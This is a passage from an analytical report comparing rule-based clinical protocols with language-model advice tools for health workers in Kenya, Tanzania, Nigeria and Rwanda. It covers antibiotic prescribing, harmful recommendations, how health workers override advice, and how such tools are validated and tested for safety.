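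A smaller study in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025 also found little effect on unnecessary drugs. Advice from a language model did not reduce incorrect or unnecessary medication, which physicians saw in about 21% of health workers' plans (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*).

### Do models recommend antibiotics when none are needed?

A simpler explanation would be that the models themselves favour antibiotics. Written tests mostly suggest otherwise, at least when the case description is clear.

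*GP or ChatGPT?* (Nguyen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to everyday respiratory infections. Four general practitioners, in Ireland, Britain, Norway and the United States, answered questions about 24 short cases, including colds, bronchitis, sore throats, sinusitis, ear infections and pneumonia. Half of the cases called for no antibiotic. Six models answered the same questions: GPT-4o, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral Large 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smallest version of Llama 3.1. The paper dates the test to August 2025, five months after publication, so the test probably took place in August 2024.

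Judged against American guidelines, four of the six models, including GPT-4o, made the right decision about whether to prescribe antibiotics in all 24 cases, while Gemini was right in 88% and Llama in 92%. The general practitioners, judged against their own countries' guidelines, scored from 83% to 92%. The scores do not distinguish needless antibiotics from missed ones. However, the lowest score by any model for any country was 83%, or four wrong decisions, so no model can have recommended antibiotics in more than a third of the cases that did not need them.

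The models did worse on dose and duration, getting both right between 0% and 75% of the time for the American cases and at most 17% of the time for the Norwegian cases. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the models learned mostly from American material. If so, they might make similar errors with Kenyan or Rwandan guidelines, unless the tool's builders put the local doses into the instructions.

Newer models do even better at deciding whether to prescribe. In September 2026, Alkhanishvili, Gogilashvili and colleagues, in *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry*, gave 20 dental cases to the free versions of Claude (Sonnet 5), Gemini (3.6 Flash) and ChatGPT, which identified its model as GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave each model every case three times in English and three times in Georgian. All 360 answers were right about whether to prescribe, including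 the 180 answers on the ten cases that needed no antibiotic. The scoring was slightly generous, because advice to start an antibiotic only if the patient got worse counted as a decision not to prescribe.

When an antibiotic was needed, the models' first choice of drug was acceptable in all 30 scored English answers but in only 21 of the 30 scored Georgian answers. The unacceptable choices usually acted on more kinds of bacteria than necessary. A health worker who asks in a language with little written medical material might therefore get sound advice about whether to treat but a worse choice of drug.

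Hospital records are a harder test than invented cases, but the best available example concerns very different patients. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) used records from 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital between 2020 and 2024. The patients were mostly elderly, and nearly two-thirds had pneumonia. An OpenAI model recommended treatment from the records, but its recommendations did not affect anyone's care. It chose powerful broad-spectrum drugs without a listed justification in 4.9% of cases, compared with 17.0% for the hospital's doctors, and its choices would have cost 45% less in the first day.

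But the model recommended no antibiotic for only 5 of the 493 patients. Doctors had given all the patients an antibiotic, and many were seriously ill, so this is weak evidence about how the model would treat colds in a village clinic. Antonie and colleagues conclude that the main difference was in which drugs the model chose, not how much antibiotic it recommended. The same pattern would explain why spending fell at Penda but prescribing hardly changed.

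Some evidence suggests that models recommend too much care in general. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians and found that most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and that several were too reluctant to suggest self-care at home. The cases concerned the level of care, not antibiotics, but a model with this tendency might also hesitate to advise a nurse to withhold a drug.

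Written cases also leave out much of what makes the decision hard, since a description of a typical cold already makes clear that the infection is viral. They usually leave out pressure from families too. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) and *MedPRESS* (2026) add such pressure by having simulated patients press a model for treatment, over ten and five turns of conversation respectively. These tests suit chatbots that talk to patients directly. At Penda, patients never see the software and press the officer instead, so the officer would still face that pressure even if the model never gave in.

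A better model may therefore not solve the problem seen in the written tests. GPT-4o already made nearly all the right decisions on clear cases, but officers who had its advice still gave antibiotics to three-quarters of feverish patients. Newer models may reason better from incomplete notes, as Agweyu and colleagues expect, but they cannot supply a test result that nobody has obtained, and officers can ignore their advice just as easily. No written test seems to have covered African children with a cough, the patients for whom ePOCT+ made the most difference.

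### Trials in Rwanda and Nigeria

Two other trials could have added evidence about community health workers. Neither seems to have published results by early December 2026.

The Rwandan trial is the silent trial that PATH announced in July 2025, with results due that September. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan. Fifty community health workers in each of two districts record their visits on a phone, with a target of 800 visits in all. Software translates the conversations from Kinyarwanda into English, and GPT-4 produces a referral decision, five possible diagnoses and a suggested treatment plan. The health workers never see this output. Panels of Rwandan general practitioners judge whether the health worker's and the model's referral decisions were each correct.

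This is the closest we have to a direct comparison between the two kinds of tool, because Rwandan community health workers follow a national protocol, using a phone app in one district and paper in the other. PATH argues that the protocol's preset questions limit what health workers can find out, so they refer some patients needlessly and others too late.

The comparison favours the model in one way, however, because the general practitioners set the standard for the main result from the transcript alone, which is also all the model receives. A health worker who refers a child because she looks very ill may appear to be wrong if nobody mentioned her appearance aloud. The model is also at a disadvantage, because the protocol's questions have shaped the conversation and it cannot ask its own. The trial concerns referral more than antibiotics, and it cannot show whether patients would do better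 with the model's advice, since nobody acts on that advice.

The Nigerian trial does let health workers use the language model's advice. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a free line that community health workers can call from a basic phone, without an internet connection, to ask the model about a patient. PATH runs the trial with Viamo, a company that provides information services by phone. The trial includes 100 health workers in Kano and Oyo states and is to continue until they have used the line for about 3,000 patients. Recruitment began on 26 June 2025.

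PATH's project summary, *CHEWA* (2025), explains that the trial builds on an earlier Nigerian study in which community health workers did well when they could phone a physician. The new trial tests whether a language model could provide the same support without a physician on call.

During the trial, though, physicians read the transcripts within the hour, and if an answer looks dangerous, one of them phones the health worker to correct it. This is a sensible way to protect patients, but their outcomes will reflect the model and the physicians together. A cheap service without the physicians might do worse.

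### How the results compare with protocols

The ePOCT+ protocol roughly halved antibiotic prescribing, while AI Consult, which uses a language model, barely changed it. The trials differed in so many ways that the rules alone cannot explain the gap. The table compares the Kenyan trial with two randomised trials of protocols in Tanzania.

| | AI Consult, Kenya | ePOCT+, Tanzania | TIMCI, Tanzania |
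|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | All ages, mostly adults | Children under 15 | Children from two months to five years |
| New tests | None | CRP, haemoglobin, blood oxygen | Blood oxygen |
| Mentoring | None added | Frequent, with a focus on antibiotics | Less than with ePOCT+ |
| Antibiotics with and without the tool | 76% and 79% of feverish patients | 42% and 73% of all sick children | No significant difference |

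The TIMCI result is the most informative here because health workers had fixed rules and their prescribing still hardly changed, much like that of the officers with AI Consult. In these three trials, prescribing fell substantially only where health workers had the CRP test and frequent mentoring as well as the software. Three trials cannot prove that the test and mentoring caused the fall, but they are reason enough not to assume that the rules caused it.

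The rules themselves probably account for some of the reduction in antibiotic prescribing. Prescribing fell by 28 percentage points in Kenya and 14 in Senegal after clinics started using protocols without a CRP test, although those studies had no comparison clinics. No study of a language model has reported a fall of that size in working clinics.

ePOCT+ was also meant specifically to reduce unnecessary antibiotics, whereas Penda wanted AI Consult to catch mistakes of every kind, and antibiotics were one of many concerns. A language model with strict instructions on antibiotics, a CRP result in the record and a mentor who follows up might do much better than AI Consult did.

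Recovery is even harder to compare. The ePOCT+ trials relied mainly on families' reports at day 7 and the Kenyan trial on physicians' judgements of events over 14 days, so the failure rates of 3.7% and 2.2% measure different things in different patients. The Kenyan researchers also hoped to show that patients did better and, unlike the ePOCT+ researchers, did not decide in advance how much worse an outcome would be acceptable.

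AI Consult would meet the ePOCT+ standard, but only after adjustment. The upper end of its adjusted interval is 1.08, well below the limit of 1.3 (when failure is this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks). The raw counts give an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.4, which would fail. Passing would also be a smaller achievement than that of the ePOCT+ clinics, which matched usual care while withholding antibiotics from hundreds more children in every thousand. Neither tool has been shown to make patients recover more often than usual care.

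No published trial seems to have randomly assigned health workers to a protocol or a language model and compared the results. A fair trial would give both groups the same CRP tests and the same mentors, and would enrol only patients whom the protocol covers. It could show how much the rules add, but it would leave out the adults and unusual cases for whom language models are supposed to be most useful.

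## Harmful advice and whether health workers catch it

Both rule-based protocols and language models leave the final decision to the health worker. A clinical officer at Penda Health can acknowledge a red alert and keep the plan unchanged, and a nurse using ePOCT+ can reject the diagnosis on the screen. Supporters of both kinds of tool present this as a safeguard, because a trained person can reject a bad recommendation before it harms the patient.

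Health workers protect patients from harmful advice only if they reject bad advice more often than good. Someone who rejected half of all advice at random would stop half of the bad advice but also lose half of the good. Clinics install these tools because health workers miss diagnoses and choose wrong drugs, so the same workers may lack the knowledge to check the advice. They do have the advantage of seeing the patient, which the software cannot do.

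### Errors in 1,469 records

Evidence on language models comes from Penda's 16 clinics between July and September 2024, when officers using version 1 of AI Consult still clicked a button to request advice from GPT-4o. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which the officer had requested the longest type of answer, comparing the officer's original notes, the model's answer and the final notes.

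They found invented or inaccurate content in 50 answers (3.4%). In 14 of these, the model misread an abbreviation or a drug name. For example, it read "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In eight others it misjudged a measurement. It called an oxygen saturation of 95% abnormal, for instance, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Officers are well placed to catch mistakes like these, since they know their own abbreviations and regularly see such oxygen readings.

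Potentially harmful recommendations were more common. The physicians found them in 115 answers (7.8%) and rated 37 as major concerns and 78 as minor. The most frequent fault was recommending the wrong medication, in 54 answers. Another 37 left out a critical possible diagnosis, and 17 gave a wrong diagnosis. In one case the officer followed the model's advice and prescribed an antibiotic the patient did not need. In another, the officer overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient.

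Most of the harmful answers would have looked acceptable to an officer who knew the guidelines. The physicians judged all but 14 of the 1,469 answers to be fully or mostly in line with local guidelines, including at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones. An answer can follow the guideline for the illness in the notes and still be dangerous if the patient has a different illness.

The physicians had safety concerns about the officers' own notes more often than about the model's advice. Before the model gave any advice, they had a concern about 547 of the records (37%), and in 137 of them they thought the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. The model had these notes to build on, so the comparison doesn't show that it was five times safer than the officers. But it does mean that the model's bad advice was given in visits where mistakes were already common.

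Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the patients who had received harmful advice and found no resulting injury. This is only mildly reassuring, because the advice ended up in the final notes of 67 patients, and finding no injuries in a group that small is compatible with a true injury rate of about 4%. The team could also have missed patients who went elsewhere when they got worse.

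The counts depend heavily on who did the scoring. Physicians scored the records after half a day of training, and only a tenth of the records had a second scorer. One evaluator reported 10 of the 37 major concerns but reviewed at most about 120 records, or 8% of the total, so that person was evidently much stricter than the others. The researchers later audited the major cases and concluded that many were matters of judgement rather than clear errors.

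### Did officers prefer the bad advice?

Officers appeared to follow 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. If so, their oversight would be counterproductive, because it would let through a larger share of the harmful advice than of the helpful advice.

Officers seemed to adopt 67 of the 115 harmful answers (58%), 25 fully and 42 partly. The 22% comes from 118 records in which the model's advice led the officer to remove or reduce a risk in the original notes. The researchers do not state the denominator, but it is probably the 547 records that had a safety concern to begin with. A fairer denominator would be the 480 records in which the model gave useful advice about the concern, which are those 118 plus 362 in which the officer kept a risky plan despite the advice. That would raise the share only slightly, to 25%.

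The bigger problem is that the two percentages measure different behaviour. Helpful advice counted as followed only if officers changed their notes, whereas harmful advice could count if it appeared in the final notes, even if the officer had written the same thing before consulting the model. The audit found that most of the major cases were omissions of this kind, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the notes, so officers counted as following the advice may only have left their notes unchanged.

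Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 harmful answers endorse the officer's existing mistake and 40 suggest a new one. An officer who never reads the answers will seem to follow 60% of the harmful advice but none of the helpful corrections, because each correction requires a change. These results would wrongly suggest that the officer prefers bad advice.

Penda's officers made no change that the physicians could attribute to the model in 917 of the 1,469 visits (62%). This inertia could explain much of the 58%, but probably not all of it, because the audit covered only the 37 major cases and the needless antibiotic shows that officers sometimes acted on harmful advice. The researchers have published the physicians' scores, so others can check how many of the 67 records involved any change.

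The finding is therefore weak evidence that officers are drawn to bad advice, and somewhat better evidence that the model often failed as a second opinion. When the model wrongly endorses a plan, the patient gets the treatment they would have received anyway, so the endorsement adds less harm than a new mistake does. But an officer who asked for advice because they doubted the plan would presumably stop doubting it after reading that it was sound.

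### One thousand red alerts

For the 2025 randomised trial of version 2, which also used GPT-4o, Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe and inappropriate. It therefore judged 4.2% of the alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

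Officers fully followed 195 of the alerts, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232 (23.2%). The panel judged the officer's decision clinically justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716 (71.6%).

At most 42 of those 716 unjustified decisions can have been failures to catch bad advice, because only 42 alerts were unsafe to any degree. The remaining decisions, at least 674, concerned advice that the panel considered safe or neutral. Even if all 232 complete refusals were unjustified, officers had followed at least part of the advice in the other 484 unjustified decisions. Typically, then, an officer followed only part of a sound alert, perhaps correcting a dose but not ordering a test.

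By the panel's standard, an officer who obeyed every red alert would have done better than the real officers did. This is a serious objection to relying on the officer's judgement, but the officers may have had good reasons that nobody wrote down, such as a patient who could not pay for the test. Obeying every alert would also mean acting on the 11 that the panel called unsafe, and the harm from one very bad instruction can outweigh many small improvements.

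The 4.2% also excludes missed mistakes, the most common type of failure among the major cases in 2024. When version 2 misses a mistake in the officer's plan, it shows a green tick or a yellow bell, so the panel has no red alert to review. The tool could therefore give a good deal of false reassurance even with a low rate of unsafe red alerts. The fall from 7.8% to 4.2% does not show that the tool became safer, because the 2024 physicians reviewed complete answers while the 2025 panel reviewed only the red alerts.

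### Adding the antibiotic anyway

Protocols usually give more predictable advice, but health workers depart from it just as freely. In Rwanda, about a quarter of the antibiotics nurses prescribed were ones ePOCT+ had not recommended. The true share may be higher if nurses there under-reported antibiotics, as health workers in Tanzania seem to have done.

Bessat, Zonon and D'Acremont (2019), in *Large-scale implementation of electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)*, interviewed 21 health workers in Burkina Faso in early 2017 about a tablet version of IMCI built by the Swiss charity Terre des hommes. About half said they sometimes added an antibiotic that the tool had not recommended, because they wanted to treat a cough, save the family a return visit or guard against something worse. One birth attendant said of children who cough badly but breathe at a normal rate, "the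 respiratory rate is not elevated, personally, I add an antibiotic."

This health worker overrode IMCI's breathing-rate rule in exactly the cases it is meant for, so she was not catching an error. She may not have known why the rule exists, since only five of the 21 participants correctly said that antibiotics do not work against viruses.

Some of the other overrides responded to real gaps in the tool. When a feverish child had a negative malaria test and no other visible cause, the tablet displayed an instruction to look for another cause and treat it, without explaining how. It had no equivalent of ALMANACH's "likely viral infection" result. For colds, it recommended home remedies such as an infusion of eucalyptus leaves. "The mothers don’t come to us for leaves," one nurse said, and it was awkward to suggest a home remedy to a mother who had travelled to the clinic for medicine.

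Health workers can accept advice to withhold a drug when they trust the reason for it. In the Rwandan centres that started with ePOCT+, Kulinkina and colleagues found that nurses gave malaria drugs to none of the 2,837 feverish children who tested negative for malaria in the first five months. Nurses in usual care gave them to only one of 2,828 such children, so this restraint did not come from the software. The results still suggest that health workers' habit of overriding advice can change, at least where they have a test for the illness and years of practice in relying on it.

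### Refusing to refer

Health workers have a better case for overriding the tool when it recommends a hospital. In the Tanzanian trial, ePOCT+ recommended referral for 582 children, and health workers referred only 119 (20%). Tan reports that clinical failure was about as common among children whose referral they rejected (4.6%) as among those whose referral they accepted (4.3%). Tan suggests that health workers may have been right to reject these referrals, because IMCI's danger signs also flag many children who do not need a hospital.

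The failure rates partly support this. Both are only slightly above the 3.7% for all children in the ePOCT+ clinics, which would be surprising if most of the 582 had been gravely ill. However, 4.3% of 119 is about five children, far too few to rule out a real difference. Clinical failure also counts a lingering cold the same as a dangerous infection. And since few of the referred children reached a hospital, the two groups may have received similar care.

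It is more worrying when health workers reject advice to refer young infants. The Burkinabe tool advised hospital referral for every baby under two months with a temperature of 37.5°C or more. Some health workers interviewed by Bessat and colleagues thought this excessive and preferred to treat some of these babies themselves. They may have been right about many of them, but a serious infection at that age can show few signs other than fever, which makes it hard to tell which babies can safely be treated without referral.

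Tanzanian health workers also often rejected diagnoses of malnutrition, which the tool derives from measurements such as weight and arm circumference. Some told researchers that the child did not look malnourished. They were probably wrong to override the tool, since judging by eye was less accurate than measuring and led to worse outcomes in studies that Tan cites. Others did not believe the result because they had entered an old or estimated measurement. They had good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but they should have weighed the child to check it.

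These cases suggest that a health worker's veto can improve on a rule when the worker knows something the rule leaves out, such as how ill the child looks or whether the family can afford the journey. A veto tends to do harm when the worker substitutes an impression or a habit for a measurement that the rule already uses well.

### Answers without an examination

A health worker can also get around a protocol by answering its questions without examining the child. ePOCT+ required answers about the main IMCI signs before health workers could continue, except for height and arm circumference, which were optional. Observers in *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* saw health workers measure arm circumference in 65% of the children who needed it but count breaths in only 29%, although the software required an answer about breathing. Measuring an arm takes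 seconds, while counting breaths takes a full minute, and the software accepted an estimated breathing rate.

The same happened with questions meant to detect the sickest children. Health workers asked whether the child could drink or breastfeed in 48% of visits, and whether the child vomited everything in 36%. Sometimes they could see the answer without asking, such as when a baby was feeding in front of them. But if they wrongly guessed that a child had no danger sign, the tablet would show none. Giving health workers the final say does not protect against this error, because they entered the wrong answer themselves.

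Clinics using the same software varied widely in how thoroughly health workers examined patients. Health workers checked at least 60% of the main signs on average in the three best clinics, and under 30% in the three worst. The mentors had concentrated on antibiotics and tablet use, so more attention to examinations might have improved practice at the weaker clinics.

A more complete examination does not guarantee a better prescription either. *Realistic Evaluation of the Integrated Electronic Diagnosis Approach (IeDA)*, which covers the Burkinabe tool, reports that compulsory steps substantially improved health workers' assessments and somewhat increased correct classifications, but increased correct prescriptions little or not at all.

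More troubling, health workers may enter false findings to get the drug they want. Someone determined to give amoxicillin could type 52 breaths a minute instead of 38, and the tool would recommend the antibiotic. The observers in Tanzania recorded whether health workers made each check, so their records would not reveal an invented number. But health workers using these tools have little need to cheat, because they can openly add an antibiotic at the end of the visit. Blocking these additions would give them a reason to enter false findings, which are much harder to detect than an open override. This is a good argument for allowing overrides even when most are mistaken.

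### When the rule misses the illness

Sometimes the rule itself is at fault, even when the health worker follows it correctly. In areas with little malaria, IMCI recommends a malaria test only for feverish children who have no other obvious cause of fever or who have travelled recently. In an early analysis of test results from the Tanzanian trial, reported by Tan, only 27% of the children who had malaria met these criteria. A health worker would have had to break the rule to test the rest.

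Later hospital admissions give a rough idea of how often both the tool and the health worker missed serious illness. By day 7, 189 children seen in the ePOCT+ clinics had been admitted to hospital, and for 76 of them (40%) the admission came later and no health worker at the clinic had arranged it. In the usual-care clinics, this was true of 59 out of 159 children (37%). The proportions are similar, so the tool does not seem to have reduced the share of admissions that the clinic failed to foresee. Not all of the 76 count against the rules, because some children probably got worse only after the visit, and others may have met the tool's conditions for referral but the health worker rejected it.

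### Who can check the advice?

There is little evidence that health workers reliably filter out bad advice. They catch some of it, as the officer who overrode the unsafe recommendation did. In the 2024 records, 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations did not appear in the final notes. But officers also ignored much of the good advice, and in the early 2025 Kano study, health workers barely distinguished a language model's good advice from its bad advice.

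Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. An officer can recognise a misread abbreviation, or a drug that the pharmacy never stocks, from everyday experience. An omitted diagnosis is harder to notice, because an officer who had thought of it would probably have put it in the notes already. One of the model's serious lapses in 2024 was failing to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Pregnancy outside the womb can cause such pain and can be fatal. An officer who had not thought of pregnancy would have seen nothing wrong with the answer.

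A protocol can prompt for such a test every time, provided its writers thought of it. This protects patients when a health worker forgets the test, but not when the rules have a gap or someone guesses an answer. In these studies, the greater danger with protocols was that health workers bypassed sound rules. With language models, the danger came both from officers ignoring sound advice and from the model failing to point out mistakes.

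Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode health workers' skills, which may leave them less able to check the tool's advice. An officer who learned to diagnose before the tool arrived can compare its advice with their own judgement, but one who has always used it may have no independent judgement to rely on. The trial lasted under three months, too short to show whether this happens.

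Supervisors could do some of the checking instead, but only if they can see who departs from the advice and why. In Nigeria, staff at each facility shared one login for ALMANACH, so supervisors could not see how each health worker used it. *Digital innovations and health information systems* recommends tracking individual use so that supervisors can direct their help, but notes that staff may have resisted the tool because they saw it as closer oversight. The researchers who reviewed the 2024 records suggest testing other arrangements for language models, such as offering advice only for certain conditions or showing it only to supervising physicians. Physicians would probably catch more of the errors, but the clinics that most need the advice have few of them.

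## What it takes to validate each kind of tool

Health workers catch only some bad advice, so a clinic needs to know how good a tool's advice is before staff start using it. Validation covers three questions that people often treat as one: whether the software does what its designers specified, whether the specification is medically correct, and whether patients fare better when health workers use the tool.

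Ahmed (2026), in *From correct arithmetic to clinical safety*, shows how far a calculator's answer can be from a guideline's, using a fluid calculator that Ahmed wrote for sick children. Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, leaves a child short of fluid. Doctors estimate the shortfall and replace it slowly, but they have often already given some fluid quickly, as a bolus. As Ahmed reads a British guideline, doctors should subtract a routine bolus from the shortfall but not one given for shock. The calculator subtracts both. For a 20 kg child who is short of 1,000 mL and has received 400 mL for shock, it therefore shows 600 mL still to give instead of 1,000.

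The calculator does its arithmetic correctly but applies the wrong rule. Ahmed's automated tests could not reveal the mistake because they were based on the same misreading of the guideline, so their expected answers were wrong too. Ahmed found it by comparing the program with the whole guideline. Correcting the rule would not show whether children recover better when doctors use the calculator.

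### Testing every path through a protocol

A computer can check very thoroughly whether a protocol follows its specification. For example, a protocol with 20 yes-or-no questions has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. At a thousand sets a second, a computer can run them all in under 18 minutes. A programmer can then search the results for anything that should never happen, such as the tool sending home a convulsing child. If the search finds no such case, the rules cannot produce one, which testing only a sample of the answer sets could not prove.

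Real protocols have more than 20 questions, and each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible sets of answers. With 60 questions, a computer testing a million sets a second would take about 36,000 years to test them all. But most rules depend on only a few answers. The rules for a burn, for example, do not use the breathing rate, so testers can run each branch separately and then check what happens when a child has several problems at once.

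Each numeric input needs only a few tests, because the advice changes only at a threshold. If breathing counts as fast from 40 breaths a minute, the tests should use 39, 40 and 41. *A Mobile Clinical Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiovascular Risk-Reduction* reports over 400 tests of single rules written this way, plus more than 70 realistic scenarios. A test with a value of exactly 3 would have exposed the contradiction in the printed ePOCT+ chart for sore throats.

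Testing decision-support software is worthwhile because faults in it are "surprisingly common", according to *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018). But even the most thorough test checks only whether the software matches the guideline. In *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, researchers generated almost every possible input for a system that checks doctors' prescriptions. They treated the guidelines as correct and did not look for errors in them.

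For ePOCT+, Tan and colleagues tested each diagnosis rather than every combination of answers. Automated tests compared what the tablet displayed with what the rules required, and team members worked through more than 500 cases at their desks.

### Deciding whether the rules are right

A computer can't determine from the rules alone whether 40 breaths a minute is the right threshold. The ePOCT+ team started from IMCI and its own earlier protocols, then looked for better evidence. Tan describes a review of 18 studies, covering 24,530 children, on which signs predict severe illness in feverish children. Few of the studies took place in outpatient clinics like those where health workers use ePOCT+. The team also surveyed 30 Tanzanian health workers about which signs they could realistically and reliably check.

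Thirteen clinicians from six medical institutions, including five clinicians who worked in Tanzania, then reviewed the Tanzanian rules. A separate panel of national experts then reviewed them, concentrating on new content and on places where the national guideline needed a lot of interpretation. In Tanzania and Rwanda, panel members took turns giving their opinions on each of these parts, discussed it, and chose the final version by majority vote. Taking turns presumably makes it harder for one senior doctor to dominate.

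Experts can vote on what goes into the software, but the majority may still be wrong. Experts approved a CRP threshold of 80 for e-POCT and later 40 for ePOCT+. Tan and colleagues concede that they often had to rely on guidelines that may not reflect the best evidence, and that they found little research on children over five.

The team next tried the tool on more than 200 patients in 20 health facilities. This revealed problems that desk tests could not have found, such as the lack of an emergency button. They revised the tool and piloted it in more than 2,000 visits, with two days of training for the health workers, before starting the large trials.

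### Why testers can only sample a language model

Nobody can list every possible input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 1,000 common words, there are 10^60 different 20-word notes. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but there are still far more sensible ones than a computer could run.

It is also harder to generalise from test results for a language model than for a protocol. If a protocol handles 39 and 40 breaths a minute correctly, and its only threshold is 40, it will handle 25 and 60 correctly too. With a language model, a good answer to one wording does not guarantee a good answer to another. GPT-4o could give sound advice on one Penda record and then misread "FGC" in the next. The model may also answer the same note differently the second time.

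Language models also lack a complete specification to test against. Penda's instructions require exactly one colour in each response, which ordinary software can check. But for most illnesses the instructions leave the medical content to the model, so reviewers have no written rule to compare the advice with. They have to judge whether it is good medicine, and Penda's reviewers often disagreed.

The software around the model still needs conventional testing. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues recorded 45 violations after a configuration error switched on AI Consult for some officers who were supposed to work without it. The red alerts that failed to display in the earlier Penda study were a similar fault, also unrelated to the quality of GPT-4o's advice.

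### How many visits without harm are enough?

If reviewers examine n visits in which health workers used a language model and find that its advice harmed nobody, how dangerous could the tool still be?

Let p be the true chance that the advice harms a patient in any one visit. The chance that one visit passes without harm is 1 − p. If visits are independent, the chance that all n pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, researchers rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out therefore satisfies:

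(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Visits without any harm | Highest rate of harm still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 40 patients harmed annually. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 30,000 visits if no patient is harmed, and about 47,000 if one is. For comparison, Penda's 2025 study needed 108 physicians to review 5,666 visits.

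These figures are optimistic because they hold only if reviewers recognise every harm, future patients resemble those in the test, and the model stays the same. They also depend on visits being independent, which is not quite true when patients see the same officer.

Even after the large Kenyan trial, the rate of serious harm from AI Consult remains uncertain. Reviewers attributed no serious events to the tool among the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI Consult group. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600, or roughly 250 patients a year at Penda, though it may well be zero. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that similar results in the two groups do not prove equal safety.

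Testing a protocol for patient harm runs into the same limit. Running a million sets of answers through it shows what the tablet will display, but not how many children will get worse because a health worker typed in a guessed breathing rate.

### Why the Kenyan trial could not settle the matter

Measuring a tool's effect on recovery requires a comparison with patients treated without it, since some people get worse whatever advice their health worker receives. The smaller the expected difference, the more patients researchers need. Agweyu and colleagues aimed for 9,000 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving the failure rate was an ambitious target that few medical tools reach.

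Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, about the size of the trial's best estimate, would take roughly 36,000 patients. This figure comes from the standard formula, with the same allowances for clustering and for patients lost to follow-up. The lack of proven benefit is therefore only weak evidence that AI Consult does not help.

Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. After the first meeting of the trial's safety board, PATH hired two independent academics to work out how many patients the trial would need to measure them. Their simulations showed that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial.

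Time was also an obstacle. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, so at that pace enrolling 100,000 would have taken well over two years, until the second half of 2027. By then the model would no longer be available, because OpenAI will shut down the last listed versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

### The Kano study: who should judge the advice?

Because rare outcomes are impractical to measure, researchers usually ask physicians to judge the quality of care. Abaluck and colleagues tested whether these judgments depend on what the physicians can see. Their study included 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from 30 January to 26 May 2025. It used the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the study's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025).

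A community health worker first examined each patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and drugs. The health worker then received the model's feedback on the plan and could revise it. Each patient therefore had two plans from the same health worker, one from before the feedback and one from after. A physician at the clinic then separately examined and treated the patient, so neither plan affected care.

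The physician later scored both plans against what the patient had turned out to need, without being told which was which. In the first weeks, a software error meant that physicians always saw the original plan first, so the researchers discarded those scores. That left 491 visits, about 450 of which had ratings. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including many whom the physician had not tested.

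After receiving the model's advice, the health workers changed the drugs in 54% of plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%. In 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care.

The physicians who had seen the patients mostly disagreed. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that by only about one percentage point. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of four points to a rise of two. Missing drugs and missing care instructions each fell by two to three points, but the number of useless tests rose by about a quarter. The share of plans with the most serious expected harm fell from 2.9% to about 2%, which may be a real benefit for a few patients or may be chance.

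The physicians correctly guessed which plan had the model's help slightly more often than expected by chance. They tended to score a plan higher when they believed the model had helped, so prejudice against AI does not explain the result.

The results for laboratory tests were similar. Under 3% of the patients in that analysis had malaria, but health workers originally ordered malaria tests for 54% of them, and the advice reduced that share to 50%. The advice also led them to order more tests for anaemia and urinary infection, but only one extra test of each kind came back positive. The share of patients with the wrong treatment for these three conditions hardly changed.

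One of the few malaria cases shows that a health worker can misapply sound advice. The model suggested confirming that the patient's malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug.

#### The same patients, two verdicts

The researchers then gave 59 of the cases to three academic physicians in Kano, with two reviewing each case. These reviewers had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, but they saw only the written notes and test results. The researchers had chosen these cases because the physician at the clinic had scored the original plan as very harmful or had scored the two plans very differently, so the cases were not typical.

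| For the 59 selected patients | Academic reviewers | Physicians who saw the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the model's advice | 16 points lower | 4 points lower, possibly chance |
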